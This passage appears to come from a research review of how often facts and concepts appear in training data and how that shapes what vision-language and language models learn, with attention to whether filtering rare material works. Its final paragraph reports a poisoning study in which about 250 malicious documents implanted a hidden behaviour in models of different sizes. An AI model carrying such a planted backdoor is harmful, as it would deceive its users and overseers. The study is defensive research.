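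Experiments that change how often a model trains on rare material give better evidence about cause. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* describes a method that selects rare concepts from LAION-400M more often during training. The resulting model did better on rare ImageNet classes than a model trained on twice as many samples without this adjustment, and only negligibly worse on common classes. More frequent training on rare material therefore raises performance on it. But the experiment changed the frequencies of many concepts at once, so it doesn't provide a slope for any one of them.

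Collecting a balanced dataset in the first place is harder. The MetaCLIP project searched the web for 500,000 words and phrases and kept at most 20,000 images for each. This cap reduces the share of common concepts but doesn't add examples of rare ones. Parashar and colleagues examined the project's statistics and found that more than half of the searches returned fewer than 50 images, presumably because the web contains so few examples of those things.

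### Combinations of concepts

These counts cover single concepts, but a model often has to handle several together. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, asked whether CLIP can handle a combination of concepts that never occurs in its training data. They took two standard retrieval tests and kept only the pictures and captions whose objects had each appeared in the training data, but never all together.

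Wiedemer and colleagues predicted performance from the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies, which is the same as averaging their logarithms. If one object has a million examples and the other has 100, the geometric mean is 10,000, whereas the ordinary average is about 500,000, so the rare object has a large effect on the prediction. They chose this average because finding a picture of two objects requires recognising both, so the chances of success multiply. They also fitted a curve to the success or failure of each search, rather than to averages over bins.

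When searching for pictures from captions, CLIP did about as well on new combinations of objects as on familiar ones. The frequencies of the separate objects predicted its success in both cases, and the trend flattened only for the best models, which were already close to perfect. When searching for captions from pictures, the results were almost as good but less convincing. In that test, 89 to 98 per cent of the items counted as new combinations, largely because captions often leave out background objects. The models may therefore have trained on pictures of many of these combinations whose captions didn't mention them.

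The model succeeded on a combination that appeared in no training documents, so counting the documents that contain all of a capability's parts can miss capabilities the model has. But the task was easy, since a model can find a picture of a dog and a bicycle by detecting each separately, without identifying how they are related. Wiedemer and colleagues expect harder combinations, such as several objects that each have their own attributes, to be less predictable.

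Accuracy also depends on which words appear together in the pretraining data. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measured co-occurrence with pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words appear together and how often they would by chance. This separates the effect of the pairing from the frequency of each word. On artificial images of pairs of concepts, models trained on LAION-400M were 14 per cent less accurate for the 5 per cent of images with the lowest values than for the 5 per cent with the highest. The correlation between mutual information and accuracy was 0.97, and the effect appeared even with common concepts. The two studies are compatible because CLIP can handle unfamiliar combinations but does better with pairs that usually appear together.

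### Newer vision-language models

A vision-language chatbot usually joins an image model, often CLIP itself, to a language model, and can inherit weaknesses from either. The effect of co-occurrence carried over to chatbots built on CLIP, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.62 on two tests that ask questions about pictures. Parashar and colleagues found that GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 chatbot with vision, could not identify a night snake, one of the rarest ImageNet classes in their counts. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) gives less direct evidence. It reports that models are worse at recognising emotions with rarer names, such as contempt and helplessness, but it measured how often the names appear in Google's collection of digitised books, not in the models' training data. Contempt may also be harder to read from a face than joy.

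Some concepts remain difficult even when the count is large. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examines things that people rarely mention in captions, such as when a picture was taken in relation to some event. Only about 0.2 per cent of the training data included this information, but in a dataset of 400 million pairs that would still be 800,000 captions, far more than most objects in Let It Wag! have. These examples are difficult to learn from because they have little in common. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, while "before a game" and "before an exam" describe scenes that look nothing alike. The same log-linear trend therefore can't be applied to counts of captions containing "before" and counts of captions containing "goldfish".

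Deletion is also harder when a model is trained in separate stages. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) describes models whose image-text training data excluded certain objects. The filter removed a pair if the text named an excluded object or if CLIP classified the image as probably showing one. The image check was included because captions can be wrong, as when a picture of a zebra has a caption about giraffes. In one of these models, the language component still recognised the excluded objects when asked about them in text, because it had learned about them in its own unfiltered pretraining.

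## Facts in language models and whether frequency is the cause

Language models, like image-text models, do better on things that are common in their training data. Kandpal and colleagues tested this with trivia questions from TriviaQA and models of 125 million to 176 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four questions with answers, followed by the test question, and the model's answer had to match an accepted answer exactly. They counted a training document as relevant to a question if it mentioned both the question entity and the answer entity. The largest model, BLOOM-176B from 2022, scored 25 per cent on questions with about 10 relevant documents and above 55 per cent on those with about 10,000.

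Going from 10 documents to 10,000 takes three tenfold increases and brought a gain of about 30 points, so the slope is about 10 points per tenfold increase:

accuracy ≈ 15 + 10 log₁₀(relevant documents)

On this line, accuracy reaches 65 per cent at 100,000 relevant documents. The line describes averages over questions grouped by document count, and Kandpal and colleagues left out groups of fewer than 500 questions. They found the same trend, with lower scores, on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

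Gu and colleagues found a similar trend when they counted only documents that answer the question. For models of about two billion parameters, accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 such documents as on questions with one to five. A model with 561 million parameters showed no trend, but it answered only about 1 per cent of the questions correctly, which left almost no room for a trend to appear.

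The contrast is starker in the small models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on Wikipedia alone. The best scored 7.4 per cent overall on PopQA, a test about people, places and things of varying popularity, but 66 per cent on questions whose two entities often appear together. Other models of similar size, trained on at least 20 times as much text, scored 9 to 15 per cent overall and 66 to 74 per cent on the common pairs. So the count needed for a given score differs between training sets, as it did for images. Gottesman and colleagues also found that models both learned and forgot common facts more often than rare ones during training. Common facts probably survive because the model has more chances to relearn them.

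### Are rare questions simply harder?

Kandpal and colleagues compared models with people to check whether models do badly on rare facts because questions about obscure subjects are harder. They took questions from Natural Questions that five people had answered with the necessary background text in front of them, and scored one person's answers against those of the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, whereas the models did worst on those. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that questions about obscure things tend to ask for simple facts, and that Wikipedia's articles on them are shorter, which makes the answer easier to find.

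When the prompt included a 300-word Wikipedia passage containing the answer, the GPT-Neo models, like people given the text, became less accurate as the number of relevant documents rose.

These comparisons show that the rare questions are not harder to understand, but not that rare facts are equally easy to recall, because the people were reading the answers rather than remembering them. Common answers may also be easier to guess. A model that has learned nothing about a poet will sometimes be right if it answers that he was born in London, but it is very unlikely to guess the right village.

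### Retraining without the documents

A better test is to change the training data and retrain the model. Kandpal and colleagues first trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text, and then took these steps.

1. They grouped TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in C4 (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and drew 100 questions from each group.
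2. They deleted every relevant document for those questions, which removed about 30 per cent of C4.
3. They trained a second model on the remaining text and compared the two models' scores on the chosen questions.

The second model did significantly worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The scores hardly differed on questions that originally had few, because the first model had done so badly on them that the second could hardly do worse.

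A log-linear relation predicts this. Deleting all the relevant documents should reduce accuracy to the level the model can reach by guessing, so the loss depends on how far above that level accuracy started. If guessing gets 10 per cent of questions right, the loss on BLOOM-176B's line would be 45 percentage points for facts with 10,000 relevant documents but only 15 points for facts with 10 documents.

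The small loss on rare facts is therefore weak evidence about whether deleting rare hazardous material would work. A model can't lose knowledge it never had, and larger models know more rare facts than this one did. The samples were also small. If the first model answered 10 of the 100 questions in a group correctly and the second answered 6, the difference could easily be chance.

The experiment has a possible confound, because the second model had 30 per cent less text and trained for 30 per cent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but a general decline would affect those questions too. The effect is probably small, since deleting a random 30 per cent of a corpus would reduce every count by about 30 per cent, which corresponds to a drop of only 1.5 points on BLOOM-176B's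 line.

A more serious limitation is that the deleted documents contained much else about the same people and places. A page that mentions Dante and Florence may also say who Dante's family were and when he left the city, and a model might use these details to work out the answer. So the experiment is good evidence that the documents matter, but not that the number of joint mentions does. It also compared keeping all the relevant documents with keeping none, so it didn't test whether accuracy falls logarithmically as more are deleted.

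Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe a more precise method. They choose facts that a model learned between two checkpoints, find the documents from that stretch of training that mention both the subject and the answer, and edit them so that the two no longer appear together. They then repeat that stretch of training from the earlier checkpoint with the edited text. An edit can change only a few words of a document.

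Nadkarni and colleagues present their results as adding to earlier evidence that links joint mentions to models' factual knowledge. But the results also show that joint mentions are not the only cause, and that the relevant documents found by existing methods do not fully explain what a model can do. One reason may be that a search misses documents that state a fact in different words. Another is that the model had already trained on earlier text, some of which may have contained the fact.

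The timing of the data may matter as well as the count. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) trained models of eight sizes on the same data in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each. For four of the sizes, it repeated the last 7 per cent of training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. On a test of whether models link occupations with the stereotypical pronoun, all four became less stereotyped, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, began to favour the opposite pronoun.

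This is strong evidence of causation because the rest of the text was unchanged. But the swap affected only the last 7 per cent of training, so it reduced the total number of masculine pronouns by about 7 per cent, a tiny change on a logarithmic scale. This suggests that recent text had more influence than its share of the total count would imply. Biderman and colleagues did not find a similar effect for passages that a model could repeat word for word, which were spread evenly through the training data rather than concentrated at the end.

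### Arithmetic

Frequency also predicts how well some models do arithmetic, although a model that had learned the rules should do equally well with common and rare numbers. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave addition and multiplication questions to GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021. The first number in each question was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. For each first number, they compared the model's average accuracy with how often the number appeared in the training data. Average accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between questions that began with 24 and those that began with 23.

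They summarised the effect as a performance gap, which is accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers minus accuracy on the least frequent tenth. The following results are for GPT-J-6B with two worked examples in the prompt.

| Task | Average accuracy | Performance gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points |

When Razeghi and colleagues instead counted how often the first number appeared within a few words of the correct answer, the gap for multiplication rose to 89.9 points. This could mean the model was partly recalling products it had read rather than calculating them.

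But the evidence for cause is much weaker here than for trivia. Razeghi and colleagues say that they are not making a causal claim and may have missed other explanations. An obvious one is that small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply. The most frequent tenth of the numbers below 100 is only about ten numbers, probably including several single digits. Most people would also do better on 5 × 17 than on 87 × 17. Even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in the training data, so we can't infer much from these results about concepts that appear in only a few documents.

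The gap disappeared when the rule was simple enough. When GPT-J-6B converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, the gap fell from 38.8 points with two worked examples to zero with eight, at which point the model was 99.6 per cent accurate. When it converted years to months, the gap was still 58.7 points with 16 examples, and average accuracy was 56.7 per cent. Frequency may therefore stop mattering once a model can apply a rule reliably.

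Biderman and colleagues repeated the multiplication test at different points in training. These are the gaps, in percentage points, with four worked examples in the prompt.

| Training steps | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
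| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The gap widened greatly in the two larger models and stayed small in the others. The table shows a more gradual change than the sudden one Biderman and colleagues describe after 65,000 steps, with gaps of around 30 points already present at 39,000 steps. Accuracy on trivia questions also rose mainly in the larger models during training.

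The accuracy gap between common and rare numbers can be small because a model has learned to multiply or because it gets few answers right for any number, as the smaller models did. As a model improves, it learns to handle the common numbers first, which widens the gap. The gap should narrow again as accuracy on the rare numbers rises. GPT-J-6B's addition results, with high accuracy and a modest gap, fit that later stage.

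The widening gap also shows that the slope changes during training. If the data is well mixed, a number ten times as common as another after 13,000 steps will still be about ten times as common after 143,000, so a fixed slope would keep the difference in accuracy between them the same. In the 12-billion-parameter model, however, the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers grew almost sixfold. A forecaster who measured the slope early in training would have badly underestimated the final gap.

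### Common answers and correct answers

A model can give the right answer because it has learned a fact, or because the right answer is the word that most often appears near the subject. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the second effect. They asked 32 BERT-type models, which learn to fill in missing words, to complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in ____."

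To separate association from knowledge, they also wrote sentences in which the usual answer would be wrong. "Paris" appears in the same sentence as "France" about ten times as often as it does with "Germany" in the training data, so a model that relies on association will complete even "Paris is not the capital of" with "France". A model gave that answer in one of their examples.

Retraining 32 models would have been very expensive, so Elazar and colleagues estimated the effect from the existing ones. They diagrammed the factors they thought influenced a model's answer, then compared cases that were as similar as possible on those factors. For each subject, they compared the answer that appeared most often alongside it to the second most frequent. In BERT-base, appearing most often with the subject made an answer about 18.5 percentage points more likely to be chosen. The average for 25 other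 models trained in a similar way was 17.8 points, while untrained models with random parameters showed almost no effect.

The effect varied widely with the kind of fact, averaging 57.6 points for capitals but only 1.9 for birthplaces in those 25 models. The effect was only 5.8 points in a RoBERTa model, which relied more on the wording of the sentence and less on the subject. All these estimates assume that the diagram includes every factor that affects both the counts and the answers, and Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can't be tested.

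This result complicates the frequency premise. If the correct answer is also the one that appears most often with the subject, association raises a model's score even if the model has not learned how the two are related. This association would pass as knowledge on a trivia test, but it would be little use to someone asking a less obvious question about the same subject.

Chan and colleagues tested the effect of frequency by changing it. Their models answered questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about three times as often in the training data, but Brazil is about 15 times as large, so choosing the more frequent name gives the wrong answer. That method often works for other pairs, because larger countries tend to appear more often in text (the correlation between log area and log frequency is 0.62).

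One study trained models of 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with a small number of sentences that compared countries correctly. At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a statistical model to see what best predicted the answers. Early in training, the best predictor was name frequency, and the language model tended to pick the country it had seen more often. It then favoured a position, such as always choosing the country mentioned last, before it began to choose the correct one. Models trained on too few comparison sentences never began to choose correctly.

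Chan and colleagues then selected text in which all the countries appeared about equally often. In the original mix, the most common country had appeared about 6,800 times as often as the rarest. Evening out both the ordinary text and the comparison sentences reduced this to 11 times. This nearly eliminated the early preference for familiar names and helped the models learn to choose the correct country sooner.

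The selection changed more than the counts, though. Getting enough mentions of Madagascar, for example, might require including more text about tropical fruit and less about American politics, and the researchers say they did not correct for such differences. The experiment also changed how often the text named the countries, not how often it stated their areas, so it doesn't show the effect of adding documents about one fact.

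The same order of learning appeared in OLMo-2 32B, a much larger model trained on natural text alone. At its first available checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of its answers in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller or earlier item, where choosing the more familiar name is usually wrong. Partial learning of the task therefore can't explain why the model's answers followed frequency. Chan and colleagues did not change the training data of the large models, so the causal evidence comes only from the small ones.

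### When the model can look up the answer

Accuracy depends much less on frequency when a model has a relevant text to read. Kandpal and colleagues tested models with passages known to contain the answer. They also ran a more realistic test in which BM25, a search program that ranks texts mainly by the words they share with a query, picked three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question. The GPT-Neo models did better with these paragraphs at every document count, and they improved most on rare facts. The search worked slightly less well for rare facts, so some dependence on frequency remained.

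Gu and colleagues found the same with a passage from the model's own training data. For one 1.9-billion-parameter model, adding a passage that contained the answer raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 22.6 to 49.2 per cent. Accuracy still rose with the number of documents that contained the answer, but more slowly than without the passage, especially on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

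Having trained on the answer also seemed to help when the prompt included the original SQuAD passage. The same model then scored 74 per cent on questions whose answers Gu and colleagues had found in its training data and 68 per cent on the rest. Some of this difference may be due to difficulty, since questions whose answers are missing from a large web corpus may concern more obscure things. But the 6-point difference is small compared with the gain from having the passage, so a model could still answer many questions about a fact filtered out of its training data if someone supplied the right text.

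Finding that text is a separate problem. When Gu and colleagues placed irrelevant passages between the useful one and the question, the model's accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 44.7 per cent with one such passage and 37.8 per cent with four. With only an irrelevant passage, it scored 19.4 per cent, worse than with no passage.

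## How model size and the data mix change the curve

Because accuracy has a floor and a ceiling, the log-linear trends in the last two sections may be the middle of an S-curve, which is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function, often called the sigmoid:

σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

The logistic function equals 0.5 when *z* is 0, about 0.05 when *z* is −3 and about 0.95 when *z* is 3. Between −1 and 1, it is so close to straight that ordinary scatter in the data would hide the bend.

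Smith and colleagues use this function to combine frequency and model size in one formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, and *S* is the number of scholarly works on a topic (in the first section, *S* was a model's score). Quality measures how well a model recalls real publications on that topic, with a maximum of 1. The constants α and β determine how much size and frequency matter, and γ shifts the curve sideways.

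### Signal and interference

The formula is based on superposition, the idea that a neural network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Each fact corresponds to a direction in a space with many dimensions. When the model retrieves one fact, it also picks up a little of every other fact whose direction overlaps with it.

1. **Interference.** Two random directions in a space of *N* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*. Larger models have more dimensions, so their facts interfere less. Smith and colleagues assume that *N* grows as a power of *P*.
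2. **Signal.** A model stores a fact more strongly the more often the fact appears. They assume that the strength is *f*^*b*, where *f* is the fact's frequency and *b* is a constant.
3. **Recall.** The model recalls the fact if the signal exceeds the interference, so *f*^*b* must be greater than 1/√*N*.
4. **Topics.** Facts within a topic follow Zipf's law, so the *k*-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to *S*^*d* / *k*^*c*. Setting *d* below 1 expresses their assumption that a fact's frequency rises more slowly than the number of papers. Solving the condition in step 3 for *k* gives the rarest fact that the model can recall, whose rank is proportional to *S*^(*d*/*c*) × *N*^(1/(2*bc*)).
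5. **Logarithms.** The logarithm of that rank is a constant plus a multiple of log *S* plus a multiple of log *P*.
6. **Sigmoid.** This sum has no upper limit but quality does, so the last step is to put the sum through the logistic function.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the sixth step is a choice, since another S-shaped function would also have kept the score within its limits. They also can't check the assumed power laws separately, because the data show only their combined effect. A good fit would therefore support the formula as a summary of the data, but it wouldn't show that superposition is the reason the formula fits.

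### The test on scholarly references

Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and received 8,913. Software compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with several catalogues, and a language model judged whether the reference was relevant. Quality is the product of the two scores. The software's verdict on whether a reference was real matched the human rating in 94.4 per cent of 301 cases, and it never accepted a fake. Matthew Smith co-founded the service that supplied the software, so the comparison excluded Smith's ratings.

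They fitted the formula to 16 dense models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Dense models use all their parameters for every token. The fit gave α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19, which produce the following predictions for quality.

| Parameters | 100 papers | 10,000 papers | 1,000,000 papers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 10 billion | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 100 billion | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
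| 1 trillion | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The bottom row is an extrapolation. Going from 10,000 papers to a million raises quality by 0.05 for the smallest model, 0.23 for the 100-billion-parameter model and 0.13 for the largest. The slope is steepest where quality is 0.5, at 0.115 per tenfold increase in papers, and falls to about 0.04 where quality is 0.1 or 0.9. A curve like this would also explain why the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers widened as the Pythia models learned arithmetic.

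Model size matters much more than the number of papers. Since α is about 3.2 times β, ten times as many parameters have the same effect as about 1,650 times as many papers. But the largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the dropout topic. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, so such extrapolations are uncertain.

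The S-curve formula explains 60 per cent of the variance in quality across 384 model-topic pairs. Model size alone explains 42 per cent, and topic frequency adds 18 points. A linear function of log *P* and log *S* explains 57 per cent, so the S-curve fits only slightly better overall.

The better evidence that the curve bends comes from its two ends. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book with different publication years. Qwen3 8B attributed references to someone called Smith on all 24 topics. These models seem to have been filling in a template, so a somewhat more common topic would have made little difference. At the other end, quality in the Llama 3.1 models rose from 0.32 at 8 billion parameters to 0.61 at 70 billion, but only to 0.64 at 405 billion. This flattening is less certain, because a fine-tuned version of the largest model scored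 0.70 and a later 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.45.

Smith and colleagues also report that the explained variance rises to between 74 and 94 per cent within families of models. The comparison with 60 per cent is misleading. According to their methods section, the fits within families used only three to six model sizes each, and a line through so few points usually fits well. The fits also appear to use each model's average over all topics, which removes most of the scatter. When the averages for all 16 models are fitted together, size alone explains 79 per cent of the variance, so staying within a family helps less than it seems. Families do differ at the same size, though. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05.

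The study can't show that frequency causes recall, and it covers one kind of fact, in English, with one prompt. The models were also free to give any references, so their answers could favor the most famous papers. The real papers recalled by Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model. Larger models therefore recall more obscure papers, as expected if interference determines how rare a fact a model can retrieve.

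### How S-curves add up to a line

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models with public sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Average accuracy rose by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and a straight line fitted to this trend explained 91 per cent of the variance between models. The slope varied widely between tiers.

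| Tier | Gain per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---:|
| 1 (best known) | 7.2 points |
| 2 | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 27.5 points |
| 4 | 29.7 points |
| 5 | 22.4 points |
| 6 | 7.7 points |
| 7 (most obscure) | 2.2 points |

Most models already did well on the first tier and hardly any did well on the last, so both slopes are low. Li fits each tier with its own sigmoid, centred on a different model size. As models grow, one tier's curve levels off while the next becomes steep, and the average of all seven is close to a straight line.

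Li's method partly guarantees this pattern. It assigned each question to a tier based on the smallest of six reference models that answered it correctly, and it discarded questions that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong. The tiers therefore had to become easy at different model sizes. The result still shows that a very straight overall line is compatible with steep curves for individual tiers. The line also depends on the choice of questions, since a test with most of its questions in tier 4 would have a much steeper slope around the size at which models learn that tier.

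Facts about the same thing can be at different points on their curves. Texts can name a famous bridge often but rarely give the year it opened. For the most prominent places and institutions in Li's questions, models got names right 73 per cent of the time and founding years 47 per cent of the time. For the most obscure, they got names right 30 per cent of the time and founding years 26 per cent.

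Total parameter count is the measure of size to use, even for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Li found that the total predicted these models' knowledge better than the number in use. The relation between size and factual knowledge has been stable. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a science test that requires more reasoning, it rose by about 2 points a month.

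### When learning is abrupt

If a smooth line is an average of facts learned at different points, then facts of equal difficulty and frequency should become learnable together. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) created such facts by inventing people and giving each a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer. They wrote biographies in varied wording, mixed them with ordinary web text and trained models on the mixture. They then asked the models to complete sentences about each person.

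One experiment trained a 410-million-parameter model on 32 billion tokens from a mix that included 1.28 million biographies. Accuracy stayed near zero when biographies made up 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 of the data, but reached 80 per cent at 0.4. On the line for BLOOM-176B, the same one-third increase in share would add only about one point. A 70-million-parameter model with fewer biographies began to learn at a share of about 0.3. With the share fixed, accuracy also stayed near zero up to a certain model size, then rose quickly above 60 per cent. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed a similar jump as the share increased.

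Longer training barely helped when the share was low. At a share of 0.2, the researchers trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, and accuracy remained near zero. The 410-million-parameter model did no better after about 200 appearances of each biography. As the share fell to about 0.4, the training the small model needed to reach a given accuracy grew in inverse proportion to the share. Below that, it grew much faster, perhaps faster than exponentially.

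These shares are far above those of real specialised sources. Wikipedia, for example, makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the training data for OLMo 2, a family of open models. But the share of the whole subject matters less than the share of each fact. In another experiment with the 410-million-parameter model, Gu, Lyu and colleagues discarded some of the biographies at random and repeated the rest more often, so that the total share didn't change. Keeping half of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to 37 per cent, and keeping 56 per cent raised it to 40 per cent. When they kept 62.5 per cent, accuracy stayed near zero. The model learned more facts from the smaller sets because each fact appeared often enough.

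They found a similar result in a less artificial setting, using Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people. They added short statements of the main facts without increasing the biographies' total share of the training data, which made those facts about three times as frequent. The model learned about 20 times as many of them. Some of the gain may have come from the simpler wording, but a log-linear relation with a gentle slope would not predict a gain this large.

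### Capacity as a knapsack

Gu, Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training allocates it to whatever reduces prediction error most. They compare this to packing a knapsack. A hiker who wants to carry as many calories as possible, and can cut every food into pieces, should pack all of the most calorie-dense food first, then the next most dense, until the knapsack is full. A food only slightly less calorie-dense than the last one packed is left out entirely.

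In a model, the competing goods are web text and the biographies. Web text contains some patterns that are very useful for prediction and many that are less so, and the benefit of each extra unit of capacity therefore shrinks. If the model's error on web text falls with capacity *M* as *A* × *M*^(−*a*), where *A* and *a* are constants, one more unit of capacity reduces the error by

*aA* / *M*^(*a*+1)

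Using that unit to store a fact reduces the error in proportion to the fact's share of the training text. The fact is worth storing only when its benefit exceeds that of learning more about web text. This gives a threshold frequency, measured here as a share of the training text:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / *M*^(*a*+1)

A model below this threshold learns nothing of the biographies, even if it has the capacity for all of them, because web text is always a better use of that capacity. Longer training doesn't change how capacity is allocated, because each source's share of the data stays the same. The biographies all cross the threshold together because they are equally frequent. In a dataset of only equally frequent facts, nothing else would compete for capacity, so the number learned would rise steadily as capacity grew.

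The theory assumes that training finds the best possible allocation, which real training only approximates. To test its numerical prediction, the researchers divided 10,000 biographies into groups that appeared at different frequencies, trained models of several sizes, and measured how frequent a group had to be for a model to learn about 80 per cent of its facts. This threshold fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.15. The theory predicted 1.28, based on how quickly error on web text fell as models grew. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

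Three families of published models showed a roughly similar pattern on PopQA, but with different slopes. This evidence is weaker because it relies on page views instead of frequency, and page views are a poor proxy for how often obscure entities appear.

The factor of 14 is not directly comparable to the 1,650 from Smith and colleagues' formula, because the 1,650 refers to the number of papers on a topic. The two would agree if a topic with ten times as many papers repeated each of its facts a little more than twice as often. That is conceivable, but nobody has measured it.

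The biographies were artificially uniform. Facts in real subjects vary in frequency and difficulty, so Gu, Lyu and colleagues expect the jump to be less visible there. Their theory still predicts a threshold for each fact, even if the subject's average score rises gradually.

### Thresholds for representations and for recall

Researchers have also looked for thresholds inside models. In some models, a single linear transformation, which multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed table and adds another list, converts the internal representation of a subject into that of the answer. For example, the same transformation might convert the representation of Miles Davis into that of the trumpet, and that of Cat Stevens into that of the guitar. If using the transformation to edit a musician's representation reliably changes which instrument the model names, the model represents the relation between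 musicians and their instruments linearly.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* examined 24 relations, such as countries and their largest cities, in three models. A relation consistently had a strong linear representation once its average co-occurrence count passed a certain level.

| Model | Average co-occurrence count |
|---|---:|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
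| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

The larger OLMo model needed about a quarter as many co-occurrences as the smaller one, whereas the exponent of 1.15 would predict about a ninth. Two models are too few to resolve this discrepancy, especially since the measures are so different. The result is also only a correlation (0.82 between co-occurrence counts and representation strength), because the researchers did not retrain the models with altered counts.

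A model can know facts without representing them linearly. OLMo-7B correctly named the constellation for 84 per cent of stars when the prompt gave five examples, although each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. The linear transformation worked for only 44 per cent of the stars. In a model of this size, a relation becomes consistently linear at a count of roughly 1,000, but a developer shouldn't assume that the model doesn't know facts with lower counts.

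The number of copies a model needs to recall a text also depends on how recall is tested. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted passages, invented biographies and test questions into ordinary training text, repeating each up to 256 times. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably improved the 8-billion-parameter model's predictions of that passage, but the model needed about 16 copies to continue it word for word. A single copy of a test question raised accuracy on PopQA. With 16 copies of a biography, the model almost always supplied a missing detail when the prompt included most of the others, but did so much less often when the prompt included only the name.

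A strict test can therefore make gradual learning look like a threshold, so a score of zero on such a test is weak evidence that a model has learned nothing. The strictness of the test doesn't explain the jump that Gu, Lyu and colleagues found, because the jump also appeared in the probability that the models assigned to the right words, which can change by small amounts.

### Absolute count or data share

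The threshold in the knapsack argument is a share of the training text, while the one for linear representations is a count. Adding more of the same data mix will eventually teach a model a subject if the count determines what it learns, but a model of fixed size may never learn the subject if the share does.

Wei and colleagues tested this by training 8-billion-parameter models on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens with the same inserted texts. Each text appeared the same number of times in both datasets, so its share of the larger one was five times lower. On nearly all the tests, the model trained on the larger dataset remembered the insertions less well. They conclude that the share determines memorisation. The experiment shows that the share matters, but not that the count is irrelevant. If the count were irrelevant, 64 copies in the smaller dataset would have the same effect as 320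 in the larger one, but they used at most 256 copies and so did not test this.

Forgetting probably explains some of the effect, because a larger dataset puts more unrelated text between one copy and the next, which gives the model longer to forget. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues varied when they inserted the texts during the training of a 1-billion-parameter model, but kept the counts and overall shares the same. The finished model didn't remember the texts when they were inserted only during the first quarter of training. It remembered more when they were inserted only during the last quarter than when the copies were spread throughout.

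Equally clear evidence shows that the count matters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that about 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a hidden behaviour in models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger model had over 20 times as much training data, so the malicious share was less than a twentieth as large. The paper concludes that an attacker may need a small, fixed number of documents rather than a percentage of the data. However, the 70-million-parameter model in the biography experiments learned almost nothing from 3,000 repetitions.

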